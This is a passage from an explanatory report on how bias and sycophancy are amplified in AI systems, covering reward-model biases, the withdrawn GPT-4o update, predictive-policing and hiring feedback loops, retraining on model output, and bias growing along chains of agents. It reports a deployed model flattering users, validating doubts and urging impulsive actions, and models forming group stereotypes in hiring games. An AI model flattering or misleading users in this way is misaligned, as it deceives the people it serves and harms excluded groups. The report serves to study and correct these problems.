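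The penalty would not remove sycophancy that the starting model already has. It also requires a program that detects, during training, when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with them. An answer can endorse a belief indirectly, through what it mentions, and training could push the model towards whatever forms of agreement the program misses.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

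OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

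A change in weights could have a large effect, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the primary signal scores a correct answer 0.5 above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer 1.0 higher. If the primary signal gets 80% of the weight and user ratings get 20%, the correct answer scores 0.2 higher overall. With β = 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer then flatters 12% of the time after training. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher overall, and the model flatters 73% of the time.

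OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The model generally did well on standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it measured users' approval, and so had the same bias as a reward based on that approval.

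In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

The case fits the theory but doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed the ratings but kept the other changes. One of those changes concerned ChatGPT's memory of its users, which OpenAI says can worsen sycophancy in some cases.

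ChatGPT's users also rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that these ratings are more biased than independent raters' would be, because users may believe a mistaken claim in their own question. A developer could test this by having users and independent raters rate the same answers.

### Other biases in reward models

Training can enlarge any bias in a reward model, and researchers have measured several. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one at the top of a standard ranking. They used questions on which each reward model normally preferred the right answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the reward models preferred the user's wrong answer 24–63% of the time.

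Researchers tested five reward models for length bias using wrong answers to school mathematics problems and correct answers that were either concise or padded to nearly three times the length. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. All five also penalised hedging. When the correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

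Reward models can also steer conversations towards mainstream English. Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models were less accurate on African American English, also varied the dialects of the prompt and the reply separately. When the prompt was in African American English, all 17 reward models scored a reply in mainstream English above one in the user's dialect. Awkward conversion into African American English may again explain some of the penalty, and some users may want a mainstream reply. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less desirable than one that used standard English.

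*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) looked for biases by having ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word. One model ranked "blacks" near the bottom, along with slurs and words for violent crimes. Another scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists". According to the paper, this is probably because words for minority groups appear disproportionately in the unsafe answers that raters reject, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves. However, one-word answers to an odd question are far from normal use, and the paper did not test whether language models trained on these rewards avoid mentioning the groups.

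Some of these preferences may come from pretraining rather than from the raters, since developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. Two reward models from the same developer, built on different language models, scored different words highly. One gave high scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while the other ranked "freedom" first. The paper's comparison of all ten also suggests that reward models inherit quirks from the models they are built on, which cleaner ratings might not remove.

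### Losing minority preferences

A majority vote among raters discards minority views before training begins. Reward training can lose those views even if the developer keeps every rating. Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. A model that starts out giving both equally often, trained with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, ends up giving short answers 98% of the time.

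The Bradley–Terry rule gives each answer a single reward, so it treats two very different populations the same way. In the first, 60% of people always want short answers and 40% always want long ones. In the second, everyone chooses short answers 60% of the time. Both produce the same ratings and therefore the same model, which almost always gives short answers, even to the 40% of the first population who never want them.

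Setting β to 1 would restore the 60–40 split, but choosing lengths at random in that ratio would suit only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users, compared with almost 60% when nearly every answer is short. To serve both groups, the model needs information about what each user prefers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Davani and colleagues showing that models that preserve individual raters' perspectives can outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. A chatbot built this way would still need a way to choose whose perspective to apply to each user. It can ask users how long they want an answer to be, but asking is less useful when raters disagree about whether an answer insults a third party, because the user's preference does not settle that question.

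### Better ratings and corrected rewards

Better ratings address the cause, but they have to be almost free of bias. If rater training reduced the preference for agreeing answers from 55% to 51%, a model trained from an even start with β = 0.1 would still agree 60% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models, which might avoid human raters' biases. But model raters can have the same bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model that followed the written principles Anthropic uses for its Claude models. The resulting rewards favoured sycophancy, although the principles explicitly discourage it.

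The bias in that reward model is visible because the model scores each answer on a list of named qualities and gives each quality a weight. A developer can see that sycophancy has a positive weight and make it negative. This change made the rewards less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on types of text left out of training. Such a model is also less able to learn a bias that depends on information outside its list.

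Ordinary reward models have no such list. Fein and colleagues instead looked for a direction in a model's internal numbers that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and then removed it. In the older reward model, this cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. The five models' average accuracy on a general test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work for sycophancy, because it could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm.

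Changing how the reward model learns may work better. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers inserted sycophantic phrases into the training data. Their modified reward model was generally more accurate than a standard Bradley–Terry one, even when the data contained many such phrases.

Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but its stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely reason is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already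 score poorly.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases. None reported the measurements needed to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved to another trait. The corrections may still have worked, and 12 of the works reported that the trained model improved overall. But the researchers proved that tests on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, because training changes which answers the model gives. A developer therefore has to train a model on the corrected reward and check several traits in its answers, including length, confidence and sycophancy.

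### Combining several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models can't remove a bias they share, just as averaging over raters can't. If three reward models score the answer that agrees with the user 0.5 higher, 0.2 higher and 0.1 lower than the correct one, their average still favours agreement by 0.2. Fein and colleagues point out that combining models can't single out and remove a particular bias.

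Averaging reward models would help most if they favoured agreement on different prompts. Shapira and colleagues tested three models that varied in design and size, but all three favoured agreement on a similar share of prompts. If these were largely the same prompts, averaging would change little.

### Open prejudice and hidden bias

Reward training can also suppress prejudice that raters recognise. Suppose the starting model gives an insulting answer 20% of the time, and raters reject that answer in 90 of 100 comparisons with a polite one. After training with β = 1, the model gives the insulting answer about 3% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it almost never does. The very low rewards for slurs show that some reward models have learned this preference. GPT-4's near-perfect score on questions about open bias is also consistent with this effect, although that test did not include a version of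 GPT-4 without safety training.

Raters can't penalise a bias they don't see. If a model gives women slightly worse career advice than men, each answer may look reasonable, and the difference appears only when someone compares many answers. This may help explain why safety training has reduced open bias more reliably than hidden bias. A developer could give the reward model evidence of such a bias by having raters compare answers to prompts that differ only in the user's name or dialect.

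## Feedback loops: when a system's output becomes its next data

Many systems influence their own later training data. The thumbs-up ratings used in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update were reactions to answers ChatGPT had written. A police force that follows a program's advice on where to patrol will record crime mainly in those places. A photo-tagging program's labels end up on the web, where its developer may collect them to train the next version. Such feedback loops can turn a small bias, or even a chance difference, into a large gap.

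### Patrols that decide where crime is found

Predictive policing programs use records of past incidents to decide where to send officers. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled these programs with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and each ball stands for a recorded crime in one of them. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols only that ball's district. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball for that district.

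The table shows how four days might go if the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball for each.

| Day | Chance of patrolling A | District patrolled | Crime found | Urn afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | Yes | 2 A, 1 B |
| 2 | 67% | A | Yes | 3 A, 1 B |
| 3 | 75% | B | No | 3 A, 1 B |
| 4 | 75% | A | Yes | 4 A, 1 B |

On day 5 the officer has an 80% chance of going to A, purely because of early luck. In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters equal to the two districts' starting numbers of balls. If each district starts with one ball, every final split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one district ends up with at least three quarters of the patrols.

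When the urn starts with many balls, their proportions hardly change. The two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379 incidents. If their true crime rates had been equal, about 62% of patrols would have gone to the first district indefinitely in an urn model that started with those numbers.

If the crime rates differ, even if they are 10% and 11%, the district with the higher rate eventually gets every patrol. Each ball for that district produces new balls 1.1 times as fast as each ball for the other, so its share of the balls keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to be proportional to crime, which would have meant a split of about 48% to 52%.

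The runaway effect can take a very long time, however. Starting from an even split with many balls, the second district would reach 90% of the urn only after the first district's count had grown about 3.5 billion times (9<sup>10</sup>). For districts that are nearly alike, old records and early luck therefore matter more in practice than the runaway effect. The effect is much faster when rates differ more. If the second district's crime rate were double the first's, a ninefold increase in the first district's count would be enough. In 1,000-day simulations based on estimated drug use in the two Oakland districts, the share of patrols sent to one district moved towards 100%, when it should have been 57%.

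Residents' reports limit the error because people can report crime no matter where the officer is. If reports match true crime and count as much as the officer's discoveries, the paper's formula gives that district about 60% of patrols.

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the crimes the officer finds. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball belongs to the other district. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and 10 to B, and a fifth of the patrols in each district find a crime. The officer finds 18 crimes in A and 2 in B. On average, the officer records a tenth of A's crimes and nine tenths of B's, or 1.8 from each, which matches the districts' equal crime rates. Survey researchers similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

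A police force can apply this filter without changing its software. The researchers ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that relies only on incident records. Without the filter, PredPol's split of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right value. With the filter, the split stayed around the right value but was still very noisy.

The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they arrest people more readily in one district, arrests are a biased proxy for crime, and the filter will preserve that bias. The correction also requires some patrols in every district, and the model leaves out any deterrent effect they may have.

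### Hiring from four invented groups

An employer can fall into a similar loop because it learns only about the people it hires. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested language models on a hiring game that psychologists had used with people. The player advises the mayor of a fictional city on 40 hires. For each vacancy, one candidate applies from each of four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player picks one, learns whether the hire succeeded and earns a point for a success. The player doesn't know that every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job.

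The jobs fall into four types, by whether people associate them with competence and with warmth. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both. The researchers' sorting index is 0 if each group's hires are spread evenly across the four types and 2 if each group works in only one type. It is 2 minus the average entropy, in bits, of the groups' job distributions. A group split evenly between two types would score 1.

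| Who made the hires | Sorting index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the newest model in each family | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Wu and colleagues tested 16 models released between 2022 and 2025, and played the game 30 times for each combination of model and prompt style. Newer and larger models sorted more than older and smaller ones from the same family, although newer and larger models usually do better on standard bias tests. When the models did not write out their reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times the older Claude 3 Haiku's.

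The sorting comes from repeating early successes. If the first Tufa doctor does well, the model's data favor hiring another Tufa doctor but include no evidence about how an Aima doctor would do. If the first Weki doctor fails, which happens one time in ten, the model may never try another. Its records then appear to show that the Tufa make good doctors, because it has hardly tested anyone else. People who played the game came to believe such patterns and afterwards rated some groups as more competent or caring than others.

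This stereotype harms only the excluded groups. It doesn't lower the player's score, because any way of choosing earns 36 of the 40 points on average. A model that only maximizes points therefore gains nothing by mixing the groups.

The jobs each group ended up in varied from game to game about as much as they did among people, so most of the sorting must have come from events in the game. Wu and colleagues also gave models a single vacancy at a time, with no feedback, and found indices between 0.03 and 0.23. These indices were based on 400 hires, for which random choice would give only about 0.02, so they don't rule out initial associations. Wu and colleagues took them as proof that the models had none because they compared them with 0.25, the value for random choice over 40 hires. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning had the highest index, 0.23, and its sorting varied least between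 games, so an initial leaning towards certain names or list positions may explain part of that sorting.

### What more exploration changes

A player explores by trying groups it knows little about, even when another choice looks safe. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 significantly reduced sorting in only one of the four models tested this way. Lowering every candidate's chance of success to 10% worked better, because early choices usually failed and the models had to try other groups. Llama 4 Maverick's index fell to 0.31 with written reasoning, but only to 1.23 without it.

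The most effective change was a bonus for variety. For each hire, the mayor gave an extra 1/(1 + *n*) points, where *n* was the number of people from that group already hired for that type of job. After three Tufa doctors had been hired, a fourth would earn an average of 1.15 points (0.9 + 0.25), while a first Aima doctor would earn 1.9 (0.9 + 1). With the bonus, almost all the models sorted people into jobs by group less than random choice would. Asking the models to be fair had a smaller effect.

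The bonus rewards variety rather than learning, which matters if the groups really differ. Suppose Aima doctors succeeded only 10% of the time. After five Tufa doctors, a sixth would earn 0.9 + 0.17 = 1.07 points on average, while a first Aima doctor would earn 1.1, so the bonus would favour the candidate who would probably fail. Wu and colleagues confirmed that the bonus lowers success rates when groups suit different jobs. But 40 hires are too few to learn whether they do. There are 16 combinations of group and job type, so even spreading the hires equally would give only two or three for each.

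Real employers also know more about candidates than which group they belong to. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Relevant information lets a model explain successes and failures by something other than group membership.

### Nurses, doctors and retraining on labels

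A loop can also form when a developer trains a new model on an old model's output. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a program that labels photographs of women who work in healthcare. Nothing in the pictures shows whether a woman is a nurse or a doctor, and the training data has two nurses for every doctor. If the program always picks the more likely label, it calls every woman a nurse, but if it chooses "nurse" at random two thirds of the time, it keeps the ratio in the data.

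Suppose the developer starts with 300 photographs that people labelled and adds 300 more before each retraining, of which the program labels 240 and people label 60. If the program always picks the likelier label, the share labelled as nurses rises from 67% to 80% after one round and 84% after two, and approaches 93% with further rounds. If the program instead samples labels in proportion to their probability, the share stays at 67% on average. As with the translated pronouns, sampling mislabels more photographs, but the errors don't all go in the same direction.

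Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a loop can go. Suppose that each model's output is never more than δ further from the human data than its own training data is. Each round adds *m* examples from people and *k* from the model. Then the bias in the model's output can never exceed the bias in the original human data by more than

δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

If the model's excess bias settles at *b*, the training data's excess settles at *bk*/(*m* + *k*), because only the model's share has excess bias. The model adds δ to that, so *b* = *bk*/(*m* + *k*) + δ, and solving for *b* gives the limit above. With δ = 2 percentage points, the excess stays below 10 points if people supply a fifth of new examples, and below 4 if they supply half. If they supply none, the formula gives no limit. The proof also assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset does.

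Experiments by Taori and Hashimoto showed how much δ matters. They used the photo collection in which an earlier program had exaggerated the share of women among cooks, and looked at activities where 60–80% of the people were labelled female, about 70% overall. The first model labelled 90% of them female, so δ was already about 20 points. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when the model supplied four fifths of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half, so fresh human labels help little when each model exaggerates this much. In activities with mostly men, the bias towards men grew.

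When δ was small, the loop did little harm. In an image set that was half dogs, the share that models labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even though the model supplied four fifths of the new labels. The classifier also became more accurate because it had more data, so a developer would have had good reason to keep retraining it.

In text generation, the size of the shift depended on how the model chose its words. GPT-2 models that searched for the most probable continuation averaged 2.5 quotation marks per passage at first and 5.7 after 13 rounds. With sampling, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. Loops can also make harmful output less common. The models that searched for the most probable continuation started with a smaller share of toxic passages than their training data, and that share fell further, from 14.5% to 11.5%.

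### Fairness collapse in a small language model

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, warned that repeated training on model output can reduce fairness as well as performance. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had the model generate new biographies and trained it on them, for five rounds. With seeded generation, the model completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, so people had still written almost half of the text. With few-shot generation, it was given three human-written examples and wrote each biography from scratch.

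After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between two professions for each person, such as nurse and physician. For every profession, the researchers compared the model's accuracy for men and women. Their gap score is the root mean square of these differences in percentage points, which gives large gaps extra weight. They also tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

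| Round | Gap score, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gap score, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text only) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0% | 16.4 | 40.6% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5% | 18.8 | 38.8% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5% | 15.6 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 26.9% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1% | 13.5 | 24.6% |

One of the largest changes was in how well the model told attorneys from paralegals. Before training on any of the biographies, it recognised male and female attorneys equally often. After training on the human-written ones, its recognition rate was 20.5 points higher for men, and after five seeded rounds it was 49.0 points higher.

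Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias worsens before a model's general abilities decline. The first seeded round fits this, because the gap score rose by 2.7 points while the exam score barely changed. But the gap then stayed about level for two rounds while the exam score fell by more than 6 points. The gap's biggest jump came after that. With few-shot generation, both measures worsened for two rounds, then the gap narrowed as the exam score fell to the level of guessing. Accuracy on professions also fell, from 80% to 72%. The gap probably narrowed because the model was failing rather than becoming fairer, since a model that doesn't use the biography makes the same mistakes about men and women.

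The researchers also point to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, which improved throughout. But they measured it on each round's own training text. A model's own writing tends to be easy for it to predict, so the improvement doesn't show that the model was working well.

Runs in which each round restarted from an earlier model, so that only the text carried over, give better evidence that bias can grow substantially with little general decline. With seeded generation, the gap score rose to 17.5 after one round while the exam score stayed at 42.2%. After five rounds, the gap score was 17.9 and the exam score had fallen only to 39.1%. With few-shot generation, the gap score was 18.9 after five rounds and the exam score had fallen to 37.3%.

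It is less clear how much of this growth comes from synthetic text, because training on the human-written biographies had already raised the gap score from 10.3 to 13.2. Results for single professions also varied widely from round to round. In the seeded runs that restarted each round, the gap for nurses was 27, 15, 8, 49 and 12 points. Not every measure of bias worsened. In the seeded runs that did not restart, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over matched alternatives rose from 57.8% to 61.3% in the first round but fell to 55.6% by the fifth. Results may differ for larger models or when developers filter synthetic text before using it.

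### Traits that persist or fade

Retraining a model on its own output often does not strengthen its tendencies. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for people. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the output, another fresh copy on that copy's output, and so on. A language model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted the trait as amplified if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

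When models trained on documents, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. Training on chat replies gave similar results, and the exceptions were fragile. One model that started with 24 examples of superstitious optimism became more superstitious each round, but with 26 examples the trait almost disappeared. Where traits did grow, the text usually became incoherent, and one model ended up writing little but lucky emojis. A developer would notice such output much sooner than a gap between male and female attorneys.

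Preference training with DPO was the exception. In each round, the researchers treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous model, but mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original. Continuing from the previous model meant that every round pushed the model further from the original. A company that keeps updating one model with feedback from users who like its current style could create a similar loop, though those users might object once the style became extreme.

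These results are compatible with fairness collapse, because a threshold of 15 points would miss a small, steady rise, and a persona such as superstitious optimism may not behave like a stereotype about a profession. The two studies suggest that retraining a model on its own text can widen some gaps between groups but does not strengthen every tendency.

### Keeping human data in the mix

Research has found that model collapse, the general decline of models trained repeatedly on synthetic data, depends heavily on whether developers discard old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that errors levelled off when each new model trained on the original human data plus all the synthetic data produced since, but kept growing when each round's synthetic data replaced the earlier data. Proskurina and colleagues discarded each round's biographies after use, which is closer to the second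 case.

A simple example shows why accumulation helps. Suppose each model estimates an average from a sample, then generates the next sample around its estimate. If each sample replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of random error, so the variance after five rounds is five times that of the first estimate. If the samples accumulate, the fifth makes up a fifth of the data and adds 1/25 as much variance as the first. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25, about 1.46 times the variance of the first estimate. It never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64 times, however many rounds follow. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) studies how widely this limit applies.

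Accumulating data is less effective against a bias that always points the same way. Suppose every model exaggerates the bias in its training data by 2 points and all batches are the same size. After five retrainings on only the latest output, the model's excess bias is 12 points. If the developer keeps all the old data, the excess is 4.9 points after five retrainings, but it grows indefinitely and reaches 10.4 points after 100. If people also supply half of each new batch, the excess stays below 4 points permanently, by Taori and Hashimoto's limit.

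Researchers disagree about how much human data is enough to prevent model collapse. According to *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), some hold that synthetic data does critical damage unless its share shrinks almost to nothing. The paper argues that keeping a fixed share of real data is one way to prevent collapse, but not the only one. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a minimum weight for newly collected real data, and its models do not collapse when the weight is above that minimum. Most of this work measures overall error, which can stay low while error for a small group grows. Developers therefore also need to check that the human data they keep includes that group.

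Developers also have to know which data came from people. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers added a hidden watermark to their translation program's output so they could avoid training on that output later. A watermark identifies only the output of systems that use it, so text from other companies' models may still end up in the training data.

### People who absorb a model's bias

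Data from people does not break a feedback loop if those people have already adopted the model's bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose job candidates. They showed little bias when they chose without recommendations, but their choices mirrored the model's bias when a biased model made recommendations. When the bias was severe, they followed the model about 90% of the time. The researchers think some participants recognised the bias but did not correct for it enough.

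Suppose two groups of candidates are equally qualified and reviewers working without a model would choose each half the time. If a model always recommends group A and reviewers follow it 90% of the time, 90% of those chosen come from group A. An employer that trains its next model on these decisions will treat them as human judgements, although they mostly repeat the old model's recommendations. If the new model always recommends the group chosen more often in its training data, it will recommend group A every time, as the program in Taori and Hashimoto's example labels every woman a nurse.

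The experiment tested only how the model influenced people, and nobody trained a new model on the participants' choices. It also took place in a laboratory, where a bad hire has no consequences. But Guilbeault and colleagues observed a similar effect outside hiring, when the pictures people found on Google changed their estimates of workers' ages in an occupation.

Bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, so most of the effect would remain. Wilson, one of the researchers, suggests that well-tuned models could make people's decisions less biased. The experiment gives limited support for this, because participants who worked alone had little bias to remove. An employer could weaken the loop by having reviewers judge a random sample of candidates before they see any recommendation, then training the next model on those judgements.

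## Bias passed along chains and networks of agents

Language models can influence one another without retraining when they work as agents in a multi-agent system, passing messages to produce one result. An employer might have one agent summarise an applicant's record, a second assess it and a third recommend a decision. The third agent reads the record along with the earlier agents' answers and reasons. If it treats those reasons as evidence, a slight bias in the first answer can grow at each step.

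Passing bias between agents doesn't change their weights, so the effect ends when the exchange does. A developer can reduce it by changing the agents' instructions, their order or the messages each one sees, which takes far fewer resources than retraining a model.

### How an answer becomes firmer

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) reproduces an exchange between four copies of DeepSeek-R1. Three users of a website, aged 50, 80 and 100, had each posted the same borderline content. Each agent had to divide 100% among the three users to show which one to prioritise.

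| | User aged 50 | User aged 80 | User aged 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Agent 2 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Agent 3 | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Agent 4 | 10% | 20% | 70% |

In one example with four agents and three users, the first agent reasoned that the oldest user's age and Hispanic background called for special care. The other three agents repeated this in nearly the same words. The second agent also guessed the other two users' ethnicities from their names. The third and fourth kept those guesses, and none of the agents added a new fact about the case.

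Counting the same opinion several times is enough to produce such a pattern. Suppose four copies of a model would each give three equally qualified applicants probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% when working alone. Each copy treats the answers it sees as independent evidence, so it multiplies their probabilities by its own and rescales the results to sum to one. For the second copy, the first applicant gets 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the others get 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 each, so the first applicant's probability rises to 0.16/0.34 = 47%.

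| First applicant's probability | Each agent sees only the previous answer | Each agent sees all earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 40% | 40% |
| Agent 2 | 47% | 47% |
| Agent 3 | 54% | 61% |
| Agent 4 | 61% | 83% |

Nothing justifies the increase, because all four copies have the same information and the same lean. Real agents discount earlier answers much more than this. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern in chains of DeepSeek agents. Their answers became firmer in both arrangements, and more so when each agent saw all the earlier answers.

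Agents respond to how an argument is worded as well as to the answer it supports. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one agent decide after reading arguments from five others. One of the five had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. The deciding agent became less accurate as the argument for the wrong answer grew from one sentence to three paragraphs.

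Agents can also drop expressions of uncertainty when they pass a message on. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent a news article through chains of 100 agents, each told to share the important parts with the next. The name of the city survived in every chain, but hedges had a half-life of one step. Later agents can therefore be told that a budget will increase when the original message said only that it was "likely to increase".

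Relaying can also make a text less certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara had agents relay ten texts about artificial sweeteners, which ranged from very tentative to extremely assertive. All ten converged on about 4.4 on an assertiveness scale from 0 to 10. Tentative texts gained up to 1.8 points and assertive ones lost up to 2.6. These agents only relayed text, while those in the DeepSeek chains also had to choose between people. This may explain why only the DeepSeek chains kept getting firmer.

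### Chains and networks of four to seven agents

Li and colleagues built their test from Discrim-Eval, Anthropic's set of questions about decisions such as whether to grant someone a visa. Models answer yes for almost everyone, which leaves little bias to measure, so Li and colleagues turned 70 of the scenarios into choices between three candidates who differed in age, gender and race.

They measured how unevenly an agent divided its probabilities with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. With *k* candidates whose probabilities, from smallest to largest, are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>k</sub>, the paper defines it as

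*G* = Σ (2*i* − *k* − 1) *p*<sub>i</sub> / (*k* − 1)

where the sum runs over *i* from 1 to *k*. For three candidates this simplifies to *p*<sub>3</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>, the gap between the likeliest and the least likely. It is 0 when all three are equal and 1 when one candidate gets everything. An answer of 60%, 20% and 20% scores 0.40.

The paper's worked example gives 0.27 for that answer because it divides by *k* instead of *k* − 1. The averages in its tables also appear to divide by *k*. This makes every score a third smaller but doesn't change the main results, which are ratios between scores. Bias amplification here means that a later agent's average score is higher than the first agent's.

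The simplest experiment used chains of four identical agents, each of which saw the reasons of all the agents before it.

| Model | Agent 1 | Agent 4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.099 | 0.163 | 1.65 |
| Qwen-Max | 0.140 | 0.212 | 1.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.270 | 0.384 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.077 | 0.109 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.133 | 0.186 | 1.39 |
| GLM-4v-flash | 0.151 | 0.194 | 1.29 |
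| Step-1-flash | 0.070 | 0.085 | 1.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.149 | 0.119 | 0.80 |

Li and colleagues describe the amplification as consistent, but Gemini's score fell by a fifth. Some of the increases are also small in absolute terms. GPT-4o's ratio of 1.41, for example, means the gap between its most and least likely candidates grew from about 12 percentage points to 16.

The score again rose for every model except Gemini when the agents in a chain had different professions (doctor, engineer, lawyer and merchant). Other chains consisted of a judge, an analyst, a "reflector" who reviewed the earlier analyses and a summariser. The reflector's score was lower than the analyst's in six of the eight models. With DeepSeek-V3, the score fell from 0.147 for the analyst to 0.091 for the reflector, below the first agent's 0.116, but rose to 0.148 for the summariser. An agent that reviews earlier work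 may therefore help more at the end of a chain than in the middle, though the experiment did not test that order.

Changing an agent's role can change its score. In one network, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.16 as a lawyer and 0.36 as a merchant. Comparisons between the first and last agents are therefore easiest to interpret in the chains of identical agents.

The researchers then tried three network shapes, each starting with a judge and ending with a summariser. The spindle widened to two agents, narrowed to a summariser and widened again. The parallel and fully connected networks each had four professionals between the judge and the summariser, with more links in the fully connected one. The last agent scored higher than the first for all eight models in all three shapes. According to the paper, the fully connected network often amplified bias the most, but in its tables the spindle had the highest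 ratio for six of the eight models. The spindle also had seven agents instead of six, so its higher ratios may be due more to the extra step than to its shape.

The table gives the ratio of the score after each network to the first agent's score. Linking four fully connected networks in a row produced the largest ratios.

| | After 1 network | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.69 | 2.01 | 1.98 | 2.04 |
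| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Both models mixed | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.45 | 1.44 |

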